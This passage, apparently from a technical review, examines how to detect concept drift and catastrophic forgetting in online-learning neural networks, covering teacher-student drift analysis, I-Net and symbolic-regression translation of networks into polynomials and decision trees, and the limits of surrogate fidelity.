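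This would be convenient for online learning, since inputs from the new task are always available. But it cannot be a general rule, because the x² learner's outputs hardly changed on its current inputs and it still lost most of its function elsewhere. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found a weaker relation in its tests on language models. The correlation between KL divergence and the loss on other tasks was 0.52 across all models, training methods and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The study estimated the divergence from only 100 examples, which may have weakened the correlation. Both studies compare a model before and after a round of training, and neither follows a network through a drifting stream.

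Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, propose a more ambitious test, which tries to separate forgetting from adaptation without labels:

1. Record the learner's current predictions on a set of inputs.
2. Let a copy of the learner generate its own answers and train on them for k steps.
3. Repeat this many times, average the resulting predictions and measure how far they are from the recorded ones.

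The copy's own answers contain no new information, so any average shift must come from the learner losing something it had already learned. Sanati and colleagues prove that a learner using exact Bayesian updates would score zero, even though its parameters change with every observation. A small neural network scored above zero throughout training, even on data that did not drift. The score rose sharply when they switched the network to a new class of data.

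The score measures how prone a learner is to forget at a given moment, but it doesn't show which knowledge was lost or whether that knowledge was still valid. For classifiers and forecasters, the test also needs inputs from outside the learner, such as a validation set, so the result again depends on the choice of P.

### A student network that tracks a drifting teacher

In all these experiments, the target function is unknown or known only through examples. Statistical physicists have long studied a simpler case where the target is fully known. A fixed "teacher" network defines the correct outputs, and a "student" network learns from them. In *Statistical Mechanics of On-Line Learning Under Concept Drift*, Straat, Abadi and colleagues (2018) let the teacher change over time. They used networks with sigmoidal units, whose output levels off for large inputs. *Supervised Learning in the Presence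 of Concept Drift* extends the analysis to rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

Student and teacher have the same form. Each has N inputs and two hidden units, and its output is the sum of the two units:

student: y(x) = g(w₁·x) + g(w₂·x)
teacher: τ(x) = g(B₁·x) + g(B₂·x)

The function g is either sigmoidal or ReLU. The inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The student takes one small gradient step for each new example. Meanwhile, the teacher's weight vectors B₁ and B₂ turn slightly in random directions but stay at length 1 and at right angles to each other. After μ examples, the overlap of a teacher vector with its original position falls to exp(−δμ/N), where δ is the strength of the drift. The distribution of inputs never changes, so this is purely real drift.

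Two sets of overlaps describe the student:

R_im = w_i·B_m and Q_ik = w_i·w_k.

The four Rs measure how well each student unit aligns with each teacher unit. The three different Qs are the squared lengths of the student's two weight vectors and the overlap between them. These seven numbers determine the student's error however many inputs the networks have, because the outputs depend on x only through the four products w₁·x, w₂·x, B₁·x and B₂·x. With random inputs of this kind, the four products follow a joint normal distribution whose variances and covariances are the overlaps.

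For sigmoidal units, the average error is

ε = 1/3 + (1/π) Σ_{i,k} arcsin[ Q_ik / √((1+Q_ii)(1+Q_kk)) ] − (2/π) Σ_{i,m} arcsin[ R_im / √(2(1+Q_ii)) ].

This error is half the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs. It is a function distance with the teacher in place of the earlier snapshot. The error is 1/3 for a student with all weights at zero and 0 for a student identical to the teacher.

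Learning typically stalls between these two points. Suppose both student units equal the average of the two teacher vectors, (B₁ + B₂)/2. All the Rs and Qs are then 0.5 and the error is about 0.02, well below 1/3, although neither unit represents a particular teacher unit. Training can stay near such a state for a long time, and physicists call this a plateau. To improve further, the student must specialise, so that each of its units aligns with a different teacher unit. If the teacher does not change, the student eventually specialises and its error falls to zero.

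Drift hinders specialisation by adding a term −δR_im to the learning equations, which continually pulls every alignment R_im towards zero. The Qs receive no such term. Stronger drift lengthens the plateaus and raises the final error. Above a critical strength, the student never specialises and only roughly approximates the teacher. In units that absorb the learning rate, this critical strength is about 0.0615 for sigmoidal networks and 0.225 for ReLU networks. Each student learns from a teacher with the same g, so the two thresholds reflect different tasks as well as different students.

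Weight decay adds deliberate forgetting. Before each update, it multiplies the student's weights by 1 − γ/N, so what the student learned μ examples ago is multiplied by about exp(−γμ/N). This can help because older examples came from a teacher that has since changed, but it also weakens the student's alignment with the current teacher. Weight decay adds the term −γR_im to the equations for R and −2γQ_ik to those for Q.

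The two kinds of network responded differently:

| | Sigmoidal | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Drift strength in the weight-decay test | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Effect of a little weight decay on the final error | Lower | Lower |
| Effect of a little weight decay on the plateau | Longer | Shorter |
| Weight decay above which the student cannot specialise | about 0.0255 | about 1.125 |

A sigmoidal network therefore needs careful tuning, since slightly too much weight decay stops it from specialising. A ReLU network tolerates a far wider range, although the limits come from tests at different drift strengths, so they are not directly comparable. The researchers suggest that the simple linear shape of ReLU lets the student learn the teacher's features from fewer recent examples. Simulations with 500 inputs gave nearly the same plateau and final errors as the equations, though the plateaus differed in length.

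The overlaps also explain why, for drift strengths between 0.036 and 0.061, a sigmoidal student without weight decay ended with a higher error after specialising than it had on the plateau. The Rs showed that its units had begun to distinguish the two teacher units, but the Qs showed that its weight vectors had grown too long, which suitable weight decay corrects. From the error alone, the student would seem to have become worse at representing the teacher.

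The analysis concerns drift and adaptation in very small networks. It does not test catastrophic forgetting, because the same inputs keep arriving and the old relation is never valid again. An analyst cannot compute the Rs for a deployed network, since they require the teacher's weights, and can compare the network only with earlier versions of itself, which may have been wrong.

### Stored inputs and the direction of change

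Comparing snapshots on old inputs requires storing those inputs. Benjamin and colleagues concede that this violates strict online learning, but argue that the stored examples take up a modest amount of memory. For a network with two hidden layers of 400 units, the extra numbers that EWC stores would take up as much space as 1,465 images of handwritten digits. With layers of 2,000 units, they would take up as much space as about 15,500 images.

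An analyst who records the earlier network's outputs on the reference inputs, as Benjamin and colleagues did, does not need to keep its weights. Without the weights, however, nobody can later find out what the earlier network would have predicted for a new reference input.

Privacy restrictions are harder to deal with than memory limits. Rules that prevent an analyst from keeping a labelled test set may also cover reference inputs, since removing the labels does not make a medical image or a customer record anonymous.

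Even with ideal reference inputs, the function distance is a single number that measures the size of a change but not its form. Suppose the toy forecaster correctly predicts 20 euros for sunny hours and 30 for dark ones. The distance is 10 if both forecasts rise by 10 euros, but it is also 10 if they swap, to 30 for sunny hours and 20 for dark ones.

An analyst could distinguish these cases by reporting the signed change separately for each kind of hour. But the analyst would have to know in advance to divide the hours by sunshine, and a real forecaster has dozens of inputs that can act in combination. As with the x² learner, the formula separates the two cases directly, because b in a + b·s stays at −10 when both prices rise and changes to 10 when they swap.

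## Translating weights into a formula

To read a learned function as a formula, someone first has to translate the network's weights, of which there may be hundreds or millions.

Marton, Lüdtke and Bartelt (2022), in *Explanations for Neural Networks by Neural Networks*, translate a network's weights into a formula using a second neural network, called an Interpretation Network, or I-Net. The I-Net takes all of the first network's weights as input and outputs a polynomial that approximates the function the first network computes. Online learning is one of their main reasons for building it. They argue that uncovering the learned function is very important for streaming data, because the formula could show whether a model has adjusted to concept drift or suffered catastrophic forgetting.

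### How to train an I-Net

The I-Net learns from a large collection of small networks. Marton and colleagues produce them from synthetic data:

1. Pick a few monomials at random, such as x₀x₁² or x₃, and give each a random coefficient between −1 and 1. Their sum is the target polynomial g*.
2. Draw 5,000 inputs, with every variable between 0 and 1, and compute g* for each.
3. Train a small network f on these examples and save its weights.
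4. Repeat with new polynomials until there are tens of thousands of networks.

The I-Net then trains on the saved weights. Its loss is the mean absolute error between each network and the polynomial that the I-Net outputs for it, averaged over all N networks:

L = (1/N) Σ_f (1/M) Σ_i |f(x_i) − g_f(x_i)|.

Here g_f is the polynomial for network f, and the x_i are M = 500 sample inputs. The inner average measures fidelity and is low when the polynomial agrees with the network. The target g* does not appear in the loss, so the I-Net has to describe what the network learned even if the network learned its target badly.

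After this training, translating a new network takes a single pass through the I-Net and requires no data from the stream.

### Writing a polynomial as a list of numbers

A neural network outputs numbers, so the I-Net needs a numerical code for polynomials. Marton and colleagues illustrate theirs with a cubic in two variables:

g(x₀, x₁) = 3x₀³ + x₀² − 5x₀x₁² − 3x₁ − 4.

Two variables allow ten monomials up to degree three, numbered from 0 to 9 in this order: x₀³, x₀²x₁, x₀², x₀x₁², x₀x₁, x₀, x₁³, x₁², x₁ and 1. The obvious encoding lists all ten coefficients as (3, 0, 1, −5, 0, 0, 0, 0, −3, −4). With ten variables, however, the list would have 286 entries, nearly all of them zero. Ordinary network outputs are rarely exactly zero, so the formula would contain many small, meaningless terms.

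The I-Net therefore outputs only the terms that are present, as five coefficients and five monomial numbers:

(3, 1, −5, −3, −4) and (0, 2, 3, 8, 9).

The user fixes the number of terms in advance. For each term, the I-Net has one output for the coefficient and a group of outputs that assign a probability to every possible monomial. This example has five coefficient outputs and five groups of ten monomial probabilities.

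This code is a poor fit for monitoring in one respect: the formula can change abruptly while the network's function hardly changes. Coefficients can change gradually, but each monomial is a discrete choice, so if x₀² and x₀x₁ have almost the same probability, a tiny weight update can swap one for the other.

### The forerunner, xRAI

Bartelt, Marton and Stuckenschmidt (2020), in *xRAI*, had already trained I-Nets with a different aim. Their loss compared the I-Net's output with the target function, so the I-Net learned to predict the function a network was supposed to learn.

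The I-Net did this well on small problems. For Boolean functions (functions of true-or-false inputs) with four or five variables, it recovered the target perfectly on every test network. With six variables, its accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing. For cubic polynomials with coefficients between −10 and 10, its mean absolute error was 2.43 with four variables and 4.91 with six, compared with 14.94 and 18.97 for random coefficients.

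Bartelt and colleagues also extracted functions from networks at intermediate stages of training, using a separate I-Net for each stage. On average, the extracted function was closer to the target than the network was, especially early in training. They point out that the I-Net has an advantage because it can output only functions from the correct family, while the network starts without that information.

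This would be a serious fault in monitoring. If a network were failing to adapt, the I-Net might still output the relation that the network should have learned, which would hide the failure. The 2022 loss removes the fault in principle by comparing the polynomial with the network's outputs. Some bias towards sparse polynomials may remain, because nearly all the I-Net's training examples are networks that learned one.

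### Symbolic regression as the alternative

Symbolic regression also produces a formula, but it does not use the weights. The analyst runs the network on many inputs, records the outputs, and has a search program look for a formula that reproduces them.

Many of these programs imitate evolution. They start with a population of random formulas and score each one by its error, often with a penalty for length. They keep the best, alter them at random, and repeat. For their comparison, Marton and colleagues ran up to 100 generations of 5,000 formulas and allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the search could return only polynomials.

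Every new network needs a new search. The search also depends on random choices, so two runs on the same network can return different formulas, whereas an I-Net always returns the same formula for the same weights.

### Speed and fidelity

Marton and colleagues compared the two methods on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and 5, 10 or 15 input variables. For each setting, they trained an I-Net on 45,000 networks and tested it on 100 others. The table gives the size of each problem and the errors on one example network per setting.

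| | 5 variables | 10 variables | 15 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible monomials up to degree 3 | 56 | 286 | 816 |
| Terms in the I-Net's formula | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Hidden units in each network | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Weights and biases the I-Net reads | 176 | 601 | 1,276 |
| I-Net error on the example | 0.0068 | 0.1436 | 0.1971 |
| Symbolic regression error on the example | 0.0373 | 0.1371 | 0.1498 |

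The I-Net took about 0.003 seconds per network, while symbolic regression took about 160 seconds. This difference matters for a network that changes every second. But 160 seconds is fast enough for an electricity forecaster that updates once a day, and symbolic regression doesn't require training 45,000 networks first.

Symbolic regression was also more accurate on average with 5 and 10 variables, although the I-Net was more accurate on the five-variable example in the table. With 15 variables the gap narrowed. The I-Net's errors varied more from network to network, and for some networks it failed to produce a reasonable formula. Marton and colleagues call the results competitive, which seems fair for 15 variables but too favorable for 5 and 10.

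Occasional failures are a particular problem in monitoring, because a single bad translation looks like a sudden change in the network. The analyst can easily guard against this by running the network and the formula on a few hundred random inputs and measuring how well they agree, which requires no labels.

In an example with one variable, an I-Net captured a change of direction that symbolic regression missed. The I-Net's formula, 3.1812x⁴ − 3.1752x³ − 0.0694, falls from about −0.07 at x = 0 to −0.40 at x = 0.75, then rises to −0.06 at x = 1, roughly matching the shape of the network's outputs. Symbolic regression returned −0.5060x, a straight line that falls throughout. Its mean absolute error was only 0.0566, against 0.0220 for the I-Net, but an analyst reading it would wrongly conclude that the output keeps falling beyond about x = 0.75.

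Marton and colleagues also added random noise to the test networks' training data, with a standard deviation of 10%, 20% or 30% of the target function's range. The same I-Nets translated these networks into formulas with little change in error. This is encouraging for noisy data such as market prices, but the underlying relation was still a sparse polynomial of the kind the I-Nets had trained on.

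In the published reviews of *Explanations for Neural Networks by Neural Networks*, one referee asked for more datasets and questioned how well polynomials could explain a deep network trained on images. Marton and colleagues left real-world tests to future work. They agreed that polynomials suit such networks poorly, but attributed this to the choice of function family, since an I-Net could also output other functions, such as decision trees.

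Each experiment was run only once, with one random seed, because training so many networks takes a long time. The results therefore don't show how much the I-Net's fidelity depends on chance.

### Formulas from layers, gradients and Taylor series

*Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2022) extends the query-based approach by searching for a separate formula for each layer. The method records each layer's inputs and outputs, then evolves a chain of formulas, each taking the previous one's output as its input. This could in principle show which layer had changed after an update. But the networks in the paper's 12 regression tests had only three to five units per hidden layer, and each search could run for 5,000 generations.

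Classifiers pose a different problem, because a network may base its decision on a simple quantity and then distort that quantity before producing a probability. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, gets around the distortion. Suppose the network's output before the final sigmoid is f(x) = φ(g(x)), where g is the simple quantity and φ an unknown increasing function. Then

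∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) ∇g(x),

so the gradients of f and g point in the same direction at every input. Wetzel searches for a formula whose gradient directions match those of the network, which makes it unnecessary to know φ. In six tests with a known decision rule, the method recovered the exact form of the rule four times and a good approximation twice.

The method discards the decision threshold, which Wetzel regards as easy to fit afterwards. Fitting it is essential for a drifting stream, because the threshold can change without changing the recovered formula. For example, if a classifier's rule changed from x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 to x₁² + 2x₂² > 2, the gradient directions would stay the same, and the method would recover the same formula.

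In a seventh test, Wetzel used data in which x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were either both above 1 or both below 1, so a classifier could rely on either product. A formula fitted to the data used only x₁x₂, but the network had learned x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Wetzel concludes that replicating a network's output is different from interpreting it. The test only partly supports this, because the first formula was fitted to the labels in the data, not to the network's outputs. The same problem can arise in streams, where two formulas can agree on every current input but diverge once the two products no longer fall on the same side of 1. Analysts should therefore check whether a formula matches the network on a wider range of inputs than the stream currently supplies.

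A third approach calculates the polynomial directly from the weights, without a search or a second network. Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *NN2Poly*, replace each activation function with the first few terms of its Taylor series and multiply out the result, layer by layer. For example, tanh(u) is approximately u − u³/3 when u is small. A hidden unit that computes tanh(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) therefore becomes

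0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − (x₁ + x₂)³/24.

In one test, ten networks learned from data generated by 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃. The two largest coefficients, averaged over the networks, belonged to the correct terms, x₁ and x₂x₃.

The approximation is inaccurate when u is large. At u = 1 it gives 0.67 instead of 0.76, and at u = 2 it gives −0.67 instead of 0.96. To keep u between −1 and 1, Morala and colleagues scale the inputs to that range and constrain the absolute values of the weights entering each hidden unit to sum to 1. They acknowledge that such constraints can make training slower and less effective. In *nn2poly*, which presents software for the method, Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2024) repeat that the approximation needs these constraints during training. An online-learning network would have to satisfy them after every update. The method also can't be applied to the networks in the I-Net experiments,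 because ReLU has a corner at zero and so has no Taylor series there.

### The smallest change a formula can reveal

Whichever method produces the formulas, their errors limit what a comparison between them can show. Let f_s and f_t be the network's function at two moments, g_s and g_t the corresponding surrogates, and e_s and e_t the surrogates' mean absolute errors on a set of reference inputs. At every input,

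g_t − g_s = (f_t − f_s) + (g_t − f_t) − (g_s − f_s).

The first bracket is the true change in the network and the other two are translation errors. Taking absolute values and averaging over the reference inputs gives

|D(g_t, g_s) − D(f_t, f_s)| ≤ e_s + e_t,

where D is the function distance. The distance between the two formulas can therefore differ from the true distance by as much as e_s + e_t.

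In the ten-variable example, the I-Net's error was about 0.14. With errors of that size at both moments, an apparent change below 0.28 may be an artefact, and a real change below 0.28 may not appear in the formulas. This margin is large because the output of a typical ten-variable polynomial has a standard deviation of only about 0.35 under the sampling rules that Marton and colleagues used.

When the x² learner forgot the curve, its function moved by 0.24 over the full range of inputs, which is below the limit of 0.28. When it later changed from x² to 1 − x², the function moved by 0.61, well above the limit. At this level of fidelity, the real drift would show but the forgetting might not. With the error of 0.022 from the one-variable example, the limit would be 0.044 and both changes would show.

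The bound describes the worst case. If the I-Net omits the same term at both moments, the two errors partly cancel and the comparison's error is smaller than the bound. An analyst could find out how often this happens by translating several snapshots from a stable period and measuring how much their formulas differ.

Close agreement between outputs is also weak evidence about individual terms. For the ten-variable example network, symbolic regression returned −x₁x₅x₉ − 0.6430x₆, with an error of 0.1371. The I-Net returned a ten-term formula with an error of 0.1436, and the two formulas shared no terms. If an analyst received one formula on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the network would seem to have learned something entirely new, even though its weights had not changed.

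The analyst can often reduce the effect of translation error. If both snapshots are still available, the analyst can compute the function distance directly, with no translation error, and use the formulas only to describe the change. An analyst who kept only the old formula (20 numbers for ten terms) can lower the limit from e_s + e_t to e_s by comparing it with the current network instead of the current formula.

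Another option is to translate only the change in the function. Symbolic regression can search for a formula that fits f_t − f_s, where the parts of the function that stayed the same have already cancelled out. An I-Net could also do this, because the difference between two networks with one hidden layer is itself such a network, with a hidden layer twice as wide. But the I-Net would have to be trained on networks of that width.

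### Reading a network that keeps learning

Marton and colleagues mention drift and forgetting when they introduce the I-Net and again in their conclusion, but they did not test it on a stream. In their experiments, each network learns one fixed polynomial and then stops training. A later test may exist, but it is not easy to find. Using an I-Net to detect adaptation or forgetting is therefore still a proposal.

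Long online training may produce weights unlike those in the I-Net's training set, though this has not been tested. All 45,000 networks in that set were trained on inputs spread evenly over the whole range. A network that has forgotten something has usually spent its recent updates on a narrower range, as the x² learner did. Its function on the old inputs may no longer resemble a sparse polynomial, and its weights may follow patterns that the I-Net was not trained on. The translation could therefore be least reliable for networks that have forgotten something, which are the ones the analyst most needs to inspect.

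The noise test is somewhat reassuring, because noisy data also alter the weights and the I-Net handled the change. But in xRAI, the I-Nets' error for polynomials began to rise slightly after about 150 passes through the training data, even though each stage of training had its own I-Net. Bartelt and colleagues suspected that the networks had begun to overfit but did not check.

Because an I-Net reads the weights in a fixed order, it may also return different formulas for two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units. This is easy to test by shuffling the hidden units of a saved network and translating it again. Any difference between the formulas comes from the I-Net.

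Researchers could address the problem of unfamiliar weights by putting thousands of small networks through artificial drifts, saving their weights along the way and adding them to the I-Net's training set. Any network can serve as a training example, including one that has drifted, forgotten or only half adapted, because the loss function compares the polynomial with the network and never uses the target. With known target functions, researchers could also use these networks for the missing test. They could check whether the formulas keep matching the networks throughout each change, and whether the formulas distinguish forgetting from adaptation when the stream error does not.

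The other risk is having to train a new I-Net whenever the forecaster's architecture changes, because each I-Net accepts a fixed number of weights in a fixed arrangement. Adding the gas price to the inputs, or a few units to the hidden layer, would require training on tens of thousands of new networks. The I-Net's output also grows with the number of input variables. With 40 variables, there are 12,341 possible monomials up to degree three, and the I-Net would have to choose among all of them for every term in the formula. Symbolic regression can query the enlarged forecaster without this training, although its search also becomes harder as the number of variables grows.

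## Explaining a network when the old data are gone

A network forgets how to handle inputs that no longer arrive, and privacy rules may prevent an analyst from storing those inputs. The analyst then has to explain the network without its training data. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) study this situation for classifiers in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*. They extend the I-Net, which originally translated a network's weights into polynomials, to output decision trees.

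A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a client's last payment was more than two months late. Each test is called a split, and each path through the splits ends in a leaf, which gives the answer. Trees suit classifiers better than polynomials do because a classifier's answer changes abruptly at the decision boundary.

### Fitting a tree to the network's answers

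The usual way to get such a tree is to query the network, as symbolic regression does, and fit a tree to its outputs with a standard tree-learning algorithm.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists TREPAN, from 1995, among the early methods that extract trees or rules from networks. Researchers usually query the network with its training data, or with inputs drawn from a statistical model of those data. If neither is available, the analyst has to guess where in the input space the data lay.

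Guessing realistic inputs is difficult when there are many variables. Suppose a dataset has 23 variables and all the real examples lie in the lower half of each variable's range. An input drawn uniformly from the full range would fall in that region with probability 1/2²³, or about 1 in 8.4 million, so 10,000 queries would almost certainly miss it. The tree would then describe the network's outputs in regions where the network was never trained.

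Marton and colleagues show the problem in an example with two input variables. Many of the data points lay in a small area at the bottom left, with few or none at the top right. Trees fitted to guessed queries reproduced a large region towards the top and missed the small area. Their fidelity, the share of real inputs on which they agreed with the network, was at most 36.2%. The I-Net's tree reached 99.8% without any queries.

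### How the I-Net produces a tree

The polynomial I-Net learned from networks that had all trained on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the tree version, Marton and colleagues train the networks on more varied data, which they generate as follows:

1. For each input variable, pick a type of distribution (uniform, normal, gamma, beta or Poisson) and two random settings of its parameters.
2. Draw a random share of the values with the first setting and the rest with the second, then scale them all to lie between 0 and 1.
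3. Label the first half of the examples class 0 and the second half class 1.

The classes differ because the two halves contain different mixtures of values, and no formula defines the correct answers. Marton and colleagues discard any dataset that a straight boundary could separate because they want harder problems.

The I-Net's loss is the cross-entropy between each network f and the tree g that the I-Net outputs for it:

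L = −(1/M) Σ_j [ c_j log g(x_j) + (1 − c_j) log(1 − g(x_j)) ].

Here c_j is the class the network predicts for input x_j, either 0 or 1, and g(x_j) is the probability that the tree assigns to class 1. If the network predicts 1, the tree adds 0.11 to the sum when g(x_j) is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. The inputs x_j are the ones that network was trained on, so the I-Net learns to match each network in the regions its training data covered. Once trained, the I-Net has to infer those regions from the network's weights alone.

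A tree with d levels of splits has 2^d − 1 splits and 2^d leaves. For each split, the I-Net outputs a probability and a threshold for every input variable. The finished tree uses the most probable variable and its threshold. Each variable needs its own threshold because 0.7 may be a sensible cut for one variable and meaningless for another. For each leaf, the I-Net outputs the probability of class 1. With three levels of splits and 23 variables, this comes to 330 outputs.

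Marton and colleagues also train an I-Net to output soft trees, the kind of surrogate proposed in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017). A standard split compares one variable with a threshold. A soft split takes a weighted sum of all the variables and converts it into a probability of going right:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

The prediction comes from the leaf whose path has the highest probability. Soft trees can follow slanted boundaries, so they usually match a network better, but they are much harder to read. A standard tree with three levels has seven thresholds, whereas a soft tree of the same size with 23 variables has 161 weights.

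### Results on eight real datasets

Marton and colleagues tested both kinds of tree on eight datasets, mostly from banking and medicine. For comparison, they fitted trees to 10,000 queries from each of three distributions: random mixtures like those used to train the I-Net, a uniform distribution and a normal distribution. They measured fidelity on real examples held back from training.

The I-Net's standard trees had a mean fidelity of 86.19%, compared with 73.20% for the best of the three query distributions. For soft trees, the figures were 92.10% and 82.82%. Querying had higher fidelity on two datasets with each kind of tree. With standard trees, these were medical insurance (90.75% against 82.71%) and heart disease (85.67% against 73.33%). With soft trees, they were medical insurance and one of the two breast cancer datasets.

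The comparison assumes that the analyst knows only how the variables in the old data were scaled. Someone who had kept a histogram of each variable could choose more realistic queries, although separate histograms would not preserve the relations between variables. Marton and colleagues did not test this intermediate case.

### The credit-default case

One of the eight datasets describes 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, and the network predicts whether each will default on the next payment. Marton and colleagues examined a standard tree fitted to queries from the random mixtures. Its first split tests whether the client paid more than 373,000 Taiwan dollars six months earlier, and if so, the tree always predicts no default.

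The tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the synthetic queries but on only 25.3% of the real test clients. Only six real clients in the whole dataset had payments above 373,000. Another 29,928 clients ended up in a single leaf that predicts default. The tree predicted no default for only seven clients, although about 78% of the clients did not default.

An analyst without the real data would see only the 82.7% figure. Random inputs can still catch a formula or tree that bears no resemblance to the network, but this case shows that they cannot establish fidelity in the region where the real data lay.

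The I-Net's tree had a fidelity of 75.8%. Its answer depends on a single split, whether the client's last payment was at least three months late. Marton and colleagues consider this reasonable and cite the clients' actual records, in which only about 29% of clients with such a delay avoided default, compared with 78% overall.

This evidence concerns the clients rather than the network. If a network had learned a mistaken rule or forgotten a correct one, a faithful tree would look implausible, so an analyst looking for forgetting can't use plausibility to measure fidelity.

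### What a constant answer would score

A surrogate that always predicted no default would agree with the credit network about 74.7% of the time, only one percentage point less than the I-Net's tree. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for copying graph neural networks, gives the general rule that a surrogate with a constant answer has fidelity equal to the share of the network's predictions that match that answer. In one of its experiments, copies made without data gave the same answer to every input in three to six of ten runs, depending on the number of queries.

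Marton and colleagues do not list the score of a constant answer, but readers can infer it from their results. *Explaining Neural Networks without Access to Training Data* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports 74.73% for some credit surrogates and 25.27% for another. These add up to 100%, as they would if the surrogates gave opposite constant answers. Six other datasets show similar patterns or repeated scores. Medical insurance has no such pattern, but its classes are nearly equal and the network is 95% accurate, so a constant answer should score about 53%.

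In the table, "best querying" is the highest-scoring of the three query distributions for each dataset, chosen with hindsight. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Constant answer (inferred) | I-Net, standard tree | Best querying, standard tree | I-Net, soft tree | Best querying, soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survival | 60.67 | 95.51 | 86.29 | 95.51 | 92.81 |
| Medical insurance | about 53 | 82.71 | 90.75 | 77.44 | 91.20 |
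| Breast cancer (original) | 68.12 | 97.10 | 83.62 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Breast cancer (diagnostic) | 71.43 | 80.36 | 56.43 | 94.64 | 97.50 |
| Heart disease | 60.00 | 73.33 | 85.67 | 100.00 | 99.33 |
| Cervical cancer | 84.71 | 84.71 | 71.88 | 85.88 | 58.35 |
| Housing loans | 86.89 | 100.00 | 96.89 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Credit default | 74.73 | 75.80 | 74.76 | 83.30 | 75.40 |
| Mean | about 70 | 86.19 | 80.79 | 92.10 | 89.32 |

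A constant answer would average about 70%, so the standard trees from the best single query distribution, at 73.20%, were barely better. The I-Net's standard trees were clearly better on average, but on cervical cancer they only equalled the constant answer. Much of the I-Net's advantage also depends on the analyst not knowing which query distribution to use. The table shows that with the right one for each dataset, the gap for soft trees would shrink to about three points.

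Some of the test sets are small. The heart disease set contains 30 patients, so each patient accounts for more than three percentage points of fidelity.

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, use a stricter standard, which includes a correction for chance agreement. They require a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8, where

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

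Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the surrogate and the network give each answer. A surrogate that always gives the same answer has a kappa of zero. If the inferred frequencies are right, the I-Net's standard trees would reach a kappa of 0.8 on three of the eight datasets (Titanic, original breast cancer and housing loans). Its soft trees would also reach it on diagnostic breast cancer and heart disease.

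Constant answers also help explain the results of the study's ablation, in which Marton and colleagues trained the tree I-Net with the older method of generating data. Mean fidelity for standard trees was 50.66% with the older method and 86.19% with the new one. On seven of the eight datasets, the I-Net trained with the older method scored exactly what one of the two constant answers would score, probably because its splits separated no real examples. The ablation shows that an I-Net can return a readable but uninformative tree when a network's training data differ from the data used to train the I-Net. Because the new method changed both the input distributions and the way of assigning labels, the separate effect of each change is unknown.

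### When a faithful surrogate misses the target

A surrogate can match a network closely and still omit what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, demonstrates this with linear surrogates for networks that predict numbers. Fidelity here is the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces:

R²(f, g) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

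On medical insurance cost data, the surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92. For predicting the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, a linear model fitted directly to the costs had 0.78, and the surrogate had 0.67.

The surrogate did much worse than the direct linear model, which is surprising. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the same data, these figures would mean that about 85% of the network's squared error was linear in the inputs. Training normally removes such simple errors, so some of the gap may come from the fitting procedure or the choice of test data. But even a perfect linear surrogate could not beat the best linear fit to the costs, so the part of the network's function that made it more accurate than a linear model must lie in the 8% of variation that the surrogate did not capture.

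Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices from the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested it on the lowest and highest 10%. The inputs shifted, but the network did not continue to learn.

| Income group | Fidelity of the surrogate | Network's error | Surrogate's error minus network's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | +0.199 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | +0.128 |
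| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | −0.086 |

In the highest group, the network's error nearly doubled while fidelity stayed the same, and the surrogate became more accurate than the network. In the lowest group, fidelity fell sharply although the network's error hardly changed. Fidelity therefore does not indicate whether a network has adapted or become worse.

A surrogate used to inspect a network should reproduce the network's mistakes, so it is not a reliable description of the market or the patients. The insurance example also shows a practical risk, which is that a surrogate with 92% fidelity could omit the one relation that the network has forgotten.

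### Old and current inputs in a stream

Marton and colleagues argue that a surrogate should match the network mainly where data are dense. In a drifting stream, the dense regions change, and a region that has no data today may be where forgetting has occurred.

Suppose a classifier has learned to predict whether the electricity price will exceed 25 euros, and the correct answer is "yes" for dark hours and "no" for sunny ones. During a dark season, an analyst queries the classifier with current inputs and fits a tree to its answers. The tree has a single leaf, "yes", and a fidelity of 100%, whether or not the classifier has kept its rule for sunny hours. On stored inputs, half of them from sunny hours, the same tree would have a fidelity of 50% if the classifier had kept the rule and 100% if it had lost it.

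Refitting the tree every week on that week's inputs can also make an unchanged classifier look as if it has forgotten something. When sunny hours stop arriving, the split on sunshine disappears from the tree because the queries have changed, even if the classifier has not. To avoid this, an analyst should fit the trees for both snapshots on the same reference inputs.

The analyst therefore needs one tree fitted to current inputs to judge adaptation and another fitted to old inputs to judge forgetting. A single small tree fitted to a mixture tends to use its few splits on whichever inputs are more numerous. The analyst should also measure fidelity separately on the two sets. *ReasonX* (2026) defines fidelity for each leaf as the estimated probability that the network gives the same answer as that leaf, which would help to locate where the tree matches the network poorly.

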